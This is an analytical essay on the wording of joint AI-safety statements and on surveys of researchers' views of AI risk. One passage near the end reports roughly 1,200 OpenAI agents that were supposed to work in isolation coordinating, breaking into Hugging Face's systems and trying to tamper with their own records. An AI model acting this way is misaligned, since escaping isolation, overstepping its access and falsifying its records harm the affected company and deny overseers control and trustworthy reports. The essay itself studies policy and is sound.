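Drafters can also manage disagreement by limiting where a definition applies. The glossary in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* has 16 entries, with a note that other authors use different definitions and that these apply only to this document. A contributor who defines "alignment" differently can accept the entry without giving up their own definition. This precision is useful, but the glossary doesn't define "trustworthy", "reliable" or "secure", which appear in the document's subtitle, or "safety".

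Verbs can make one demand weaker than others in the same statement. In the Venice statement, IDAIS participants wrote that states "should mandate" regular testing of models for dangerous abilities. For the most capable models, states "could require" independent experts to approve a developer's safety case (its argument that the system is safe) before further training or deployment. The weaker verb is attached to the measure that would let outsiders stop a company. A regulator can read "could require" as a recommendation, while a company can read it as one option among several.

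A passive sentence can leave out who has to act. The English text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published after Ditchley Park reads, "Sufficient human control needs to be ensured". A government and the developers could each assume that this was the other's job. In the Chinese version, "we" must ensure it, but "we" might mean the scientists, their countries or humanity.

An unranked list lets signatories agree without deciding which items matter most. Bengio and colleagues set out about 35 research priorities under seven headings, from cyber misuse to loss of control, and introduce each group with the words "Priorities include". Someone who cares most about child safety and someone who cares most about loss of control can both endorse the list, but a funder with money for only three projects would still have to decide which to support.

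### Telling deliberate vagueness from other kinds

If an earlier draft used a precise term where the final text is vague, that would be good evidence that someone blurred the wording on purpose. Comparing successive statements can provide weaker evidence. The Beijing statement repeated the Ditchley Park demand for a third of research budgets. Six months later, in Venice, the scientists asked instead for international research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. Somebody may have objected to the one-third figure, or the scientists may not have wanted to apply it to a different kind of fund.

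Concordia AI describes a similar change in safety commitments by Chinese companies. The December 2024 version mentioned AI agents and robots. The July 2025 version mentioned neither and referred to risks in "frontier fields", a term it did not define. Between the two versions, the number of companies rose from 17 to 22. The new wording covers more kinds of AI. The drafters may also have made it less specific to attract more signatories, although Concordia does not report that any of the new companies asked for the change.

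When people explain a phrase differently after publication, as Schneier and the Center for AI Safety did, that is evidence that the phrase has two natural readings, but not that the drafter planned the ambiguity.

If a phrase is vague in only one language, translation is the more likely cause. The Ditchley Park sentence may lack a subject simply because English-speaking scientists like to write in the passive. Haste should leave vague wording throughout a text, including in passages that nobody disputes, but the weaker verb in the Venice statement is attached to one of the most burdensome demands. Haste does not explain the Global Call either, which took until September 2025, although some of Segerie's team had expected to finish it within ten days of the Paris summit that February.

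A text for the general public may be vague because the details would bore people. If so, the convener should be able to produce a technical version that the same signatories accept. The Global Call's FAQ is not such a version.

The Global Call's wording is probably open partly because researchers do not yet know how to define clear red lines. The Venice participants wrote that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed the definition of clear red lines as a research problem, in a document that no head of state had to sign. But the organisers also left out a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which needs no further research. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep that decision. The organisers perhaps omitted the ban because including one red line would have raised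 the question of why the others were missing.

### When the details come due

Some researchers who study organisations treat ambiguity as an obstacle to acting together, while others treat it as a resource (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010). In the cooperative described in *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), vague job descriptions made key posts unworkable and led to a crisis, but vague bylaws allowed the members to reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. Vagueness may have done more harm in the job descriptions because people have to follow them every day. If so, it should do little harm in an appeal to governments and a great deal in a rule that an inspector has to enforce.

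Segerie defends the Global Call by arguing that the exact threshold matters less than having one, as with the limits regulators set on the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant. He adds that a technical body could define the details after a treaty and revise them as the science improves.

Vague red lines can be made precise later. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024 without specifying them in detail. A year later his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, and an accompanying report tested 18 models against them. But the two organizations wrote the framework without needing the consent of rival companies or governments.

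Disagreement about the Global Call appeared within days. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons. Segerie welcomed the session as a breakthrough for red lines. When a critic complained that the wording was useless, Segerie replied that this was "not the red line we have been advocating for". Yet the FAQ's examples include a ban on deploying AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, which is very close to what Guterres said. The critic also expected the call to cause confusion and conflict later, and Segerie conceded that the negotiations could be painful.

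By mid-2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries. The same six areas of risk came up each time, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and loss of control, and the organisers see this as "potential convergence". Areas are easier to agree on than limits, because people who all want cyberattacks on the list may still disagree about which ability should keep a model off the market. The FAQ for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has become more precise about this. At the launch, its cyber example was a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The website now adds three minimum cases, one of which is AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The people who signed in September 2025 have not had to accept that addition.

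## Comparing statements and versions: breadth against specificity

The Global Call for AI Red Lines names no red lines but gives governments a deadline. Other joint texts contain a figure but no deadline, or neither. If broad support requires vague wording, a text signed by a wide range of people should be less specific than one signed by similar people. Eight texts published between March 2023 and September 2026 allow a rough check.

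### Scoring a demand

One way to score a text is to take its most specific demand and give a point for each of five details, if it is stated precisely enough for an outsider to check later: who must act, what they must do, how much, by when, and on what condition. "Immediately" earns a point because people can see whether work stopped, but "urgently" and "significant" do not.

The pause letter of March 2023 scores well on this measure, with four points. In the passage quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the signatories called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This specifies an actor, an action, a length of time and a starting date, each worth one point. The signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause "quickly". This condition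 earns no point because "quickly" sets no deadline.

Even the strong parts of the demand were less precise than they looked. Within days, the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which refer to models *larger* than GPT-4, while the letter refers to *more powerful* ones. A small, efficient model could be more powerful than GPT-4 without being larger, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. The letter keeps its point for quantity only because it specifies a six-month pause.

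The letter's other demands, such as those on auditing, liability and public funding for safety research, have no amounts or dates and would score one or two each. The score therefore reflects only a text's most specific demand. It also doesn't measure how drastic a demand is or how firmly the signatories make it.

| Text | Names | Countries | People from leading AI companies | Length | Most specific demand | Score |
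|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 eventually | Many | A few employees | About a page | All AI labs stop training systems beyond GPT-4 at once, for at least six months | 4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350 at launch | Many | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 22 words | None | 0 |
| Ditchley Park statement, October 2023 | 19 | China and several Western countries | No company heads | About a page | Leading developers spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety | 3 |
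| *Managing extreme AI risks*, May 2024 | 25 | 6 | None, by listed employer | 4 pages | Technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | 3 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 200 at launch | Many | OpenAI's chief scientist | About a page | Governments agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | 3 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 800 at launch | Many | No company heads | 30 words | A ban on developing superintelligence | 1 |
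| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at launch | Not listed | All signatories | Short statement | The US government supports work on tools for pacing AI | 1 |
| Paper on an intelligence explosion, September 2026 | 22 | 3 | OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others | About 8 pages, plus notes | Frontier companies report on how far they have automated research (policymakers "should consider" requiring this) | 2 |

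Some of these scores are debatable. "Pacing the Frontier" gets a point for its actor, the US government, but none for its action, because the government could "support" an international effort with a speech or with a billion dollars. A more generous coder would also give it a point for the action. The number of countries is also a crude measure of range, since a Canadian and a British professor may hold the same views.

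### Two texts from the same spring

The pause letter had nearly a hundred times as many signatures as the sentence on extinction had on its first day. But the Future of Life Institute stressed in its FAQs that the call was specific and addressed "a very small pool" of organisations. Almost everyone who signed was outside those organisations and had nothing to pause.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the sentence but not the letter. The sentence had far fewer signatures overall, but far more support among the people the letter would have bound. Judging by the number of signatures would therefore wrongly suggest that the letter had broader support.

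Some people from the industry did sign the letter. The Decoder lists three DeepMind researchers, Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, and Elon Musk. Stability AI was best known for generating images and had no language model as capable as GPT-4, so it could have kept training language models while OpenAI paused. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Neither fact shows that the two men signed in bad faith, but a signature from someone who might gain from a pause is weaker evidence of breadth than a signature from someone who would lose from one.

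The letter also shows how little an earlier agreement can settle. Its case for a pause, as reproduced in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), begins with the 2017 Asilomar principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the Asilomar principles but rejected the pause that the letter's organisers derived from them. He could do both without contradicting himself because the principle doesn't specify how much care is commensurate.

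The two texts are as close to a controlled comparison as this subject offers, since they appeared nine weeks apart and drew on overlapping groups of signatories. In those nine weeks, though, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, the White House summoned the heads of the companies, and Sam Altman asked the US Senate for regulation. Some of the company heads might have signed a firmer text in May than in March. But the objections that Altman and Hassabis made to the pause suggest that the absence of that demand from the May text mattered more than these events.

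### The same paper, seven months apart

Comparing successive versions of one text keeps the participants nearly constant. The policy paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* first appeared in October 2023, a week before the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and *Science* published a later version in May 2024. In between, the paper went through editors and referees, and two dozen authors had to approve the changes. People expect this kind of process to weaken a paper's demands.

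| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | Technology companies and public funders should give safety and ethical use at least a third | The same share |
| Outside access | Regulators need access to advanced models before deployment | Regulators should make developers admit external auditors from the start of development |
| Exceptionally capable models | Governments must be ready to license their development and to pause it | Governments must also be ready to restrict these models' autonomy in key roles and to halt deployment |
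| Until laws are in place | Companies should promise particular safety measures if their models show particular dangerous abilities | The same demand |

None of the four demands became weaker, and two became stronger. The demand for access gained an earlier starting point and a clearer description of who would receive it, the kind of improvement that consensus drafting is supposed to prevent.

The change of title is consistent with this. The first version's title referred to "AI risks" and the second's to "extreme AI risks", a narrower and more alarming subject. But the journal may simply have preferred a sharper title, and the authors do not explain the change.

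Government action explains the firmer demands fairly well. Days after the first version came out, the US government ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, and the British and American governments then set up institutes to test models themselves. By May 2024, a call for regulators to have access before deployment would have gone little further than what some governments were already seeking, so authors who wanted to stay ahead of policy had to ask for more.

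The comparison is not direct evidence about breadth, since the group hardly changed. According to the affiliations in the version that Bengio and colleagues posted, it consisted of academics and one researcher at RAND, an American policy institute. The group was international, with three professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing and one from a law university in Shanghai, but nobody was listed as working for a company that would have had to admit the auditors.

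### What happened to one third

The demand for a third of research budgets is the easiest to trace across texts because drafters either keep a number or drop it. It appeared twice within about a week in October 2023, in the policy paper and in the Ditchley Park statement. The repetition is less surprising given that all four conveners of the Ditchley Park meeting co-wrote the paper.

The dialogue's Beijing statement kept the figure in March 2024, as did the *Science* version in May, but the Venice statement that September used the vaguer phrase "significant fraction". In the Shanghai statement of July 2025, the scientists asked developers and researchers to invest in several lines of safety research but did not specify a share. On the scale above, the budget demand fell from three points to at most two.

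The dialogues stayed small between March and September 2024, and the same few scientists continued to convene them. They did not open up to company executives or hundreds of new signatories, so the loss of detail over that period does not look like a simple exchange for breadth.

The figure of one third may have become less sensible by 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Much of that goes on computers and buildings, but research budgets have grown too. A third of a research budget was already a lot of money for a small field in 2023, and by 2025 it might have been more than safety researchers knew how to spend well. In that case, a careful lone author would also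 have dropped the number.

Companies can make numerical promises when they choose the number themselves. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. This suggests that asking companies to commit a third might not have worked, regardless of the need for consensus.

### Two editions of a research agenda

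Both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* score zero because neither contains a request to anyone outside research, but they differ in coverage. The first edition had three main topics: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after they are built. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth and still excluded policy research.

The agenda became more detailed while its contributors still ranged from Chinese and American companies to campaigners for strict regulation. The drafters could add detail without losing that range because the scope rule had already excluded limits on what companies may train. Such limits would heavily burden some contributors' employers, so specifying them would have divided the group. Contributors have little reason to object to an added research topic, since nobody has to work on it.

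### A ban in thirty words, and a request to Washington

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task, lasting until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, but no head of a leading AI company signed.

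The Statement on Superintelligence probably has the widest political range of signatories among the eight texts, and only the pause letter makes a demand as drastic as its call for a ban. It scores one for specificity because the organisers named no government that should pass the ban and set no test for scientific agreement or public support. A convener can apparently unite people as far apart as Bannon and Rice behind an extreme demand if nobody has to discuss the details. Bargaining models that put all texts on one scale from weak to strong don't allow for this combination of broad support, a drastic demand and little detail.

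"Pacing the Frontier", the letter from employees of AI companies, came nine months later and is almost the reverse. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. Newspapers wrote about plans to *slow* AI, but the letter's verb is milder, since pacing a runner can mean holding her back or keeping her going.

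SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all the first-day signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worked at companies building advanced models. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 signatories, from employers that included Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. That is less than a twentieth of the pause letter's total, but it includes far more of the people who would have to carry out a pause.

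Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told journalists that OpenAI, one of the signatories' employers, had also helped to shape the petition's language. He may have meant a few suggestions from colleagues who signed it, or something closer to corporate approval. Either way, the organisers had a reason to listen, because both OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. It is unclear from Altman's remark whether OpenAI had anything removed.

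The request was mild, but not everyone who wanted more was disappointed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi, who fears that AI will kill people on a vast scale, called the letter the most important open letter in years. He was encouraged partly by how many insiders were willing to sign anything of the kind. A firmer letter with 50 names would have been less encouraging in that respect. A convener who thinks like this gives up specificity on purpose, to get evidence of support that a detailed proposal could not supply.

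### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Two months after "Pacing the Frontier", 22 authors published a paper on what might happen if AI systems took over the research that improves them. They fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. The paper has the most detailed list of policies of any text in the table, and people from rival companies wrote it together, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Listed employers can hide ties to industry. The paper lists Dawn Song as a Berkeley professor, but Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, says she is also a vice president at Meta, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

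The two papers are worth comparing closely because seven of the 22 also wrote the *Science* paper: Hinton, Bengio, Song, Jeff Clune, Sheila McIlraith, Philip Torr and Sören Mindermann. The 2026 author list adds senior company staff and includes none of the Chinese professors from the 2024 list. All its institutions are in Britain, Canada and the United States, although Chan and colleagues thank someone for a Chinese translation.

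The demands changed too. The 2024 text said that regulators *should* require access for auditors, that governments *must* be ready to halt development, and that developers should carry the burden of proof that risks are acceptable. The 2026 text uses firm wording for only three broad priorities: policymakers should urgently obtain visibility into the automation of AI research, develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. Nearly all the concrete measures come under some version of "should consider", which appears six times.

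The measures themselves are fairly strong. They include placing independent inspectors inside certain AI companies, as the US government does at nuclear power stations, limiting how much a model's abilities may increase within a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research tasks in data centres. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz put their names to options that would constrain their own employers. But the text also leaves open "whether and how" policy should govern companies' decisions to train and deploy ever more capable systems, which a company could take to mean that having no regulation would be acceptable.

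No demand in the paper has a number or a date. The authors consider reporting rules most justified for companies at the frontier or above "some meaningful threshold", which they leave to policymakers to set. They want governments to know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, but they do not ask for the share spent on safety, which seven of them had wanted to set at a third. For alignment and safety research, they suggest tax incentives, prizes and similar help if existing incentives fall short.

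The company authors may not be the only explanation for all this, because the paper gives some reasons of its own. In an endnote, Chan and colleagues admit that it is "tricky" to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one. Lawmakers can't sensibly write a law that takes effect at a threshold until they know what to measure. The authors also worry that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except its favourite, an argument for caution that a professor with no industry ties might make.

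### Hedges that follow the evidence

The paper's factual claims are hedged as heavily as its demands, but the reasons for hedging the claims are easier to check. The central question is whether automated research would speed up or slow down. Better AI systems would amount to more and better researchers, but each further advance would be harder to find. Chan and colleagues summarise this balance in a number, *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

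They cite a study with central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and use the averages behind those estimates to calculate how much progress could speed up. Software improvements now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

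This assumes that *r* stays constant and that no other obstacle arises. The 90 per cent intervals for the three areas start at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so in two of the three the data are compatible with progress that slows down. The evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion is mixed, and the authors say they have no direct evidence on long training runs. A single author using the same studies would also have had to write "could", so these hedges are poor evidence of dilution.

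If anything, the group may have been a little bold. The five-week figure is in the main text, while the intervals are in an endnote. The abstract describes AI as "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years", but after discussing the evidence the group expects only "much more substantial automation" over that period.

The company authors also allowed embarrassing facts into the paper. It describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated with one another, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with their own records. OpenAI had already published its version of the incident, so Pachocki was not revealing a secret, but he could have asked his co-authors for a vaguer example.

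Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian news report, notes that the paper's authors speak only for themselves. This disclaimer keeps Horvitz's views from being attributed to Microsoft, but it does not let him disown a paragraph. Members of the UN panel attached a notice to their report that nobody need endorse every point, and neither the main text nor the notes of this paper contain one. Each author is therefore answerable for the whole paper, and one who disliked a firm demand would have had more reason to ask for "should consider".

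### Hedges that fall off in summary

The wording became firmer again in short summaries, whether other people or the authors themselves wrote them. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is a one-page summary from GovAI, the research organisation where the paper's lead author, Alan Chan, works. The summary drops "should consider". Policymakers "should urgently prioritize" the three goals, and the measures follow as ways of reaching them. The paper's limits on the growth of abilities within a given period become "a speed limit on capabilities growth", and its "superhuman" systems become "superintelligent" ones that could "irreversibly escape human control".

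The page names the paper's 22 authors, but GovAI does not indicate whether they all approved this wording. If they did, nobody had made the hedges in the longer text a condition of signing. If a few staff wrote it, the difference between the two versions is weak evidence of how the paper might have read with fewer authors, because summary writers also cut qualifications to save space.

Journalists shortened the paper further. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, writes near the top that self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion, and lower down that the authors consider this far from certain. He lists "mandatory reporting of incidents" among their suggestions, but leaves out that they only suggested considering it. Many readers will have read a firmer text than the one the authors agreed on, so any softening that rival companies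 did obtain was partly undone on the day of publication.

### Company names or the calendar

Three of the eight texts in the table include a number in their recommendations for AI companies: the pause letter, the Ditchley Park statement and *Managing extreme AI risks*. None of the three lists the head or chief scientist of a leading AI company as a signatory or author, but four of the other five texts do. If the three texts with numbers had been chosen at random from the eight, the chance of including none of those four would have been 1 in 14.

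This fits the view that how many people sign matters less than whether the text needs the signatures of the people it would bind. But timing explains it equally well. All three numbers are in the four earlier texts and none is in the four later ones, which would also happen by chance once in 14 times. Perhaps authors stopped using numbers after 2024 because the science of thresholds proved harder than they had hoped, or because governments had begun to act and a different kind of advice had become useful. The two explanations differ on only two texts, neither of which has a number. The extinction statement was early but had the company heads, which favours the explanation based on who signs. The superintelligence statement favours timing, since it was late and had no company heads.

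Eight texts with so many authors in common are far too few to decide between these explanations, and they are not a random sample. The texts also had different purposes. A single sentence written for newspapers can't describe an audit regime, while a paper in *Science* has to be longer than a sentence. Length alone accounts for some of the difference in detail between the 22-word statement of 2023 and the eight-page text of 2026.

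Several cases don't fit a simple trade-off between breadth and specificity. The pause letter had the most specific demand and, for more than two years, the most names. The *Science* paper became more specific through revision while keeping almost the same authors. In Venice, the dialogue scientists dropped their number without any obvious gain in breadth. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the Global Call even though it sets a deadline that anyone will be able to check in January 2027. The deadline applies to governments rather than OpenAI, which may be why it was acceptable.

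Pachocki's signatures give the best evidence that a text can be weaker than its signatories would accept. He signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and by the end of September he had co-written a paper that lists inspectors inside companies and limits on the growth of AI's abilities as options governments "should consider". He would therefore probably have agreed to more than the letter's single request. Similarly, Hinton and Bengio had called for a ban on superintelligence a year before they helped write the paper. They may have changed their minds, or thought that a paper with company scientists on it would do more good than another petition. They are also only two of 22 co-authors, and nobody has published what the other 20 would have written alone.

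## What experts say one by one, set beside what they sign together

If researchers' individual survey answers are stronger or more varied than the joint statements they sign, the need for agreement is only one possible explanation.

### What 1,580 researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

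The best-known question asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high estimates. AI Impacts asked the question in three versions, and across all 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of people put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the 2023 survey had produced a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent.

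The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported an older poll, put it between 2040 and 2050. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. It isn't clear why two questions that sound so similar got answers 56 years apart.

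The response rate was 10 per cent, and the people who didn't reply might think quite differently. Still, 51 per cent of 1,489 is about 760 people, and 26 per cent is about 390. The Center for AI Safety launched its one-sentence statement on extinction with just over 350 names. A convener could in principle have found as many signatories among the respondents for a sentence containing the words "at least 25 per cent", though people answer a survey more readily than they sign a statement.

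### The strongest sentence that nearly everyone would accept

Suppose these respondents were a drafting group, and a convener proposed the sentence "There is at least an *x* per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment." Each respondent could accept any *x* up to their own estimate. About half would accept the sentence with *x* at 10.

The lower end of the distribution has to be estimated. One simple assumption is that the logarithms of the respondents' odds follow a bell curve. The two reported shares (51 per cent answered 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent answered 25 per cent or more) then determine the curve. It implies an average answer of about 18 per cent, which matches the reported average, a figure not used in the fitting.

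| Share of respondents who must accept | Strongest version they would accept |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | "At least a 10 per cent chance" (1 in 10) |
| 90 per cent | "At least a 1.4 per cent chance" (about 1 in 70) |
| 99 per cent | "At least a 0.25 per cent chance" (1 in 400) |

If 30 respondents picked at random each had a veto, they would typically settle on about 0.4 per cent. The last row of the table is the least reliable, because people answer in round numbers and some may have written zero. If more than one in a hundred wrote zero, no version of the sentence would satisfy 99 per cent of respondents.

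The Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence contains no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 in 400 could comfortably sign it. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 400 chance of extinction amounts to 20 million expected deaths, easily enough to justify a "global priority". The English version of the Ditchley Park statement dates from October 2023, the same month as AI Impacts' third survey. Its claim that AI "may pose" an existential risk is also compatible with almost any estimate above zero. Both texts therefore make factual claims about as weak as a near-unanimity rule would produce.

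Agreement did not necessarily dilute the joint statements. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A statement that put the chance at 10 per cent or more would have struggled to win the support of even a simple majority of them.

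The signatories of the 2023 statement were probably more worried than the respondents to AI Impacts' survey that year. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the survey before anyone had spoken, and the median member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment between 40 and 60 per cent. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and two years had passed, but they also note that the audience had chosen to come. If the signatories were more like that audience than like the survey respondents, most of them could have accepted a much stronger sentence.

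Conveners could report the spread of estimates instead of choosing one number. They could write, "Half of the researchers who replied put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and a quarter at 25 per cent or more", which is more specific than anything in the two statements of 2023. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both sign that sentence, because it describes researchers' opinions and leaves the size of the risk open.

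### What researchers want done, and what worries them

The surveys match the recommendations in joint texts better than they match the warnings. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one, while 72 per cent wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Conveners who left out a pause but kept a request for safety funding chose the demand that most researchers supported, so the missing pause is weak evidence of dilution.

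Opinion may have shifted since December 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports a poll by the website Cybernews in which nearly 40 per cent of 103 AI researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems. In a sample that small, this result is hard to distinguish from 34 per cent.

The subjects of joint texts are harder to explain as a lowest common denominator. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of researchers thought AI's role in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, just 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any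 answer. Some of the best-known joint texts nevertheless lead with extinction or loss of control, rather than the more widely shared concern about false information, because their conveners picked the subject before asking anyone to sign.

Researchers also disagree about which risks come first, even after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 categories of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which people rate each item anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the results after three rounds. When each expert named a top three, weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often, but in only 26.8 per cent of the lists. Four other risks each appeared in more than 21 per cent. If the contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* were similarly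 split, its unranked list of research priorities may simply have reflected their views accurately.

The same panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel could be this specific despite spanning 37 countries because the method combines the experts' ratings and nobody has to sign the result. The definition is generous, though, since a very expensive cyberattack would count.

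### How wide an honest forecast would be

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies prediction, runs LEAP, a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. Its members are experts from several fields, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. One wave in autumn 2025 included 277 experts, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025): 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks.

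The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey wave from April and May 2026 that included a question on artificial general intelligence. The Institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, though newspapers tend to quote the 2050 date without the 80 per cent it depends on.

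The Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24 per cent to agriculture and 11 per cent to the rise of humans. They gave the remaining 30 per cent to smaller effects, such as that of credit cards.

Some of this range reflects individual experts' uncertainty, and some reflects disagreement between experts, which averages and medians can hide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when experts were asked in 2025 how likely AI was to help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them said 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent.

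The second *International AI Safety Report* allowed for three outcomes, from a slowdown to a dramatic acceleration, and that range looks less evasive beside these answers. Experts answering alone a few months later were spread about as widely, so the range was probably a fair account of what people thought. The report could also have said, without taking sides, how many experts leaned toward each outcome.

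Experts can be wrong as a group. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If expert opinion also lags behind the evidence, a joint text that is milder than the evidence may match that opinion quite well.

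Some of the panel's answers are also easy to misread because they are predictions of what other members will say. In one case, the average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would describe the AI of 2030 as closest to a "rapid progress" scenario. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute at first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and changed it after readers objected.

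### Eight weeks of argument

Drafting meetings are supposed to let participants persuade one another, not just add up their opinions. The Institute has twice tested whether such persuasion happens. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and superforecasters worked together to estimate threats to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the AI specialists thought extinction from AI this century much more likely than the superforecasters did, and that neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

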